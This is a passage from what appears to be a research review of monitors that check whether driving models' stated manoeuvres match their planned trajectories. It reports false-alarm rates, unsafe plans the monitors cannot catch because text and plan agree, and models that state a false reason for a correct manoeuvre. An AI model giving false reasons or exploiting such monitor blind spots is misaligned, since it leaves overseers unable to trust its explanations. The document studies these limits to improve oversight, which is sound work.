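Lane data helped every judge, mainly by preventing false alarms on bends. Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. For example, when a car should have stopped, Qwen3.5-4B flagged it for creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. Other errors came from missing information, since a judge can't properly check "keep distance" without knowing where the other car is.

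The monitored model can produce ten plans per second. The only monitor that comes close to that rate is Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of writing text, and it has the most false alarms. A monitor may not need to check every plan, because successive plans overlap, but nobody has established how often it would need to check.

### Mismatches and unsafe plans

Mismatch seems to be a warning sign, since seven of the nine unsafe trajectories were mismatches. If mismatch and safety were unrelated, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand. But one person assigned most of the labels for both mismatch and safety, so a single error of judgement could affect both.

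Most mismatches were harmless, however. With Claude Opus 5.5 and lane data, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. If ordinary driving resembled this deliberately varied sample, a monitor checking ten plans per second would raise about two false alarms every second. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

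In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their text, so this kind of monitor can't catch them. All these tests used recorded outputs, so they don't show whether reacting to an alarm would make the driving safer.

A system can look for a better action instead of only raising an alarm. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues did this for a robot handling objects on a table. According to *Drive the Thoughts*, their system samples several sequences of actions and simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model then selects one whose outcome fits the robot's written plan. In driving, this would help only if the candidates were really different, and MindDrive's mostly weren't. If the plan were mistaken, the system would still choose the action that best matched it.

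### A matching decision with a false reason

High agreement means less when the vocabulary is small, because outputs match by chance more often. On the ten CARLA routes, Zhang and colleagues reduced ORION's statements and plans to two options, yielding and not yielding. The statements and plans agreed on 70.6% of frames, but unrelated outputs with the same yielding rates would have agreed on about 70%. On the same two options, Commit2Drive's statements and plans disagreed only 2% as often as chance would predict, compared with 98% for ORION.

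A model can still give a false reason for a manoeuvre it states correctly. For example, it might write "decelerate because of the cyclist" and the car might slow down when there is no cyclist. A program that checks the speed would pass this output. The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* might pass it too, because they only compare the manoeuvre with the trajectory and rely on people to remove unreliable texts first. That filter matters most for complicated manoeuvres. People judged 40 of 52 texts about following another car reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

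Enforcing the decision doesn't show why the model made it. Neither DriveMA's meta-action nor Commit2Drive's decision sentence contains a reason. If the decision is to slow to 4 m/s, Commit2Drive's planner receives the same z whether the cause was a cyclist, a parked van or a false detection. The list of detected objects may be accurate, but it doesn't show which of them led to the decision.

Commit2Drive makes part of a grounding test easy, because the detections reach the language model as sentences. One could delete only the sentence about the cyclist and see whether the decision changes from "slow" to "keep speed". Deleting the sentence about an irrelevant parked car would serve as a control. The cyclist would still be in the camera images, so a full test would also have to erase it there, as Manalu and colleagues did for other models. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.
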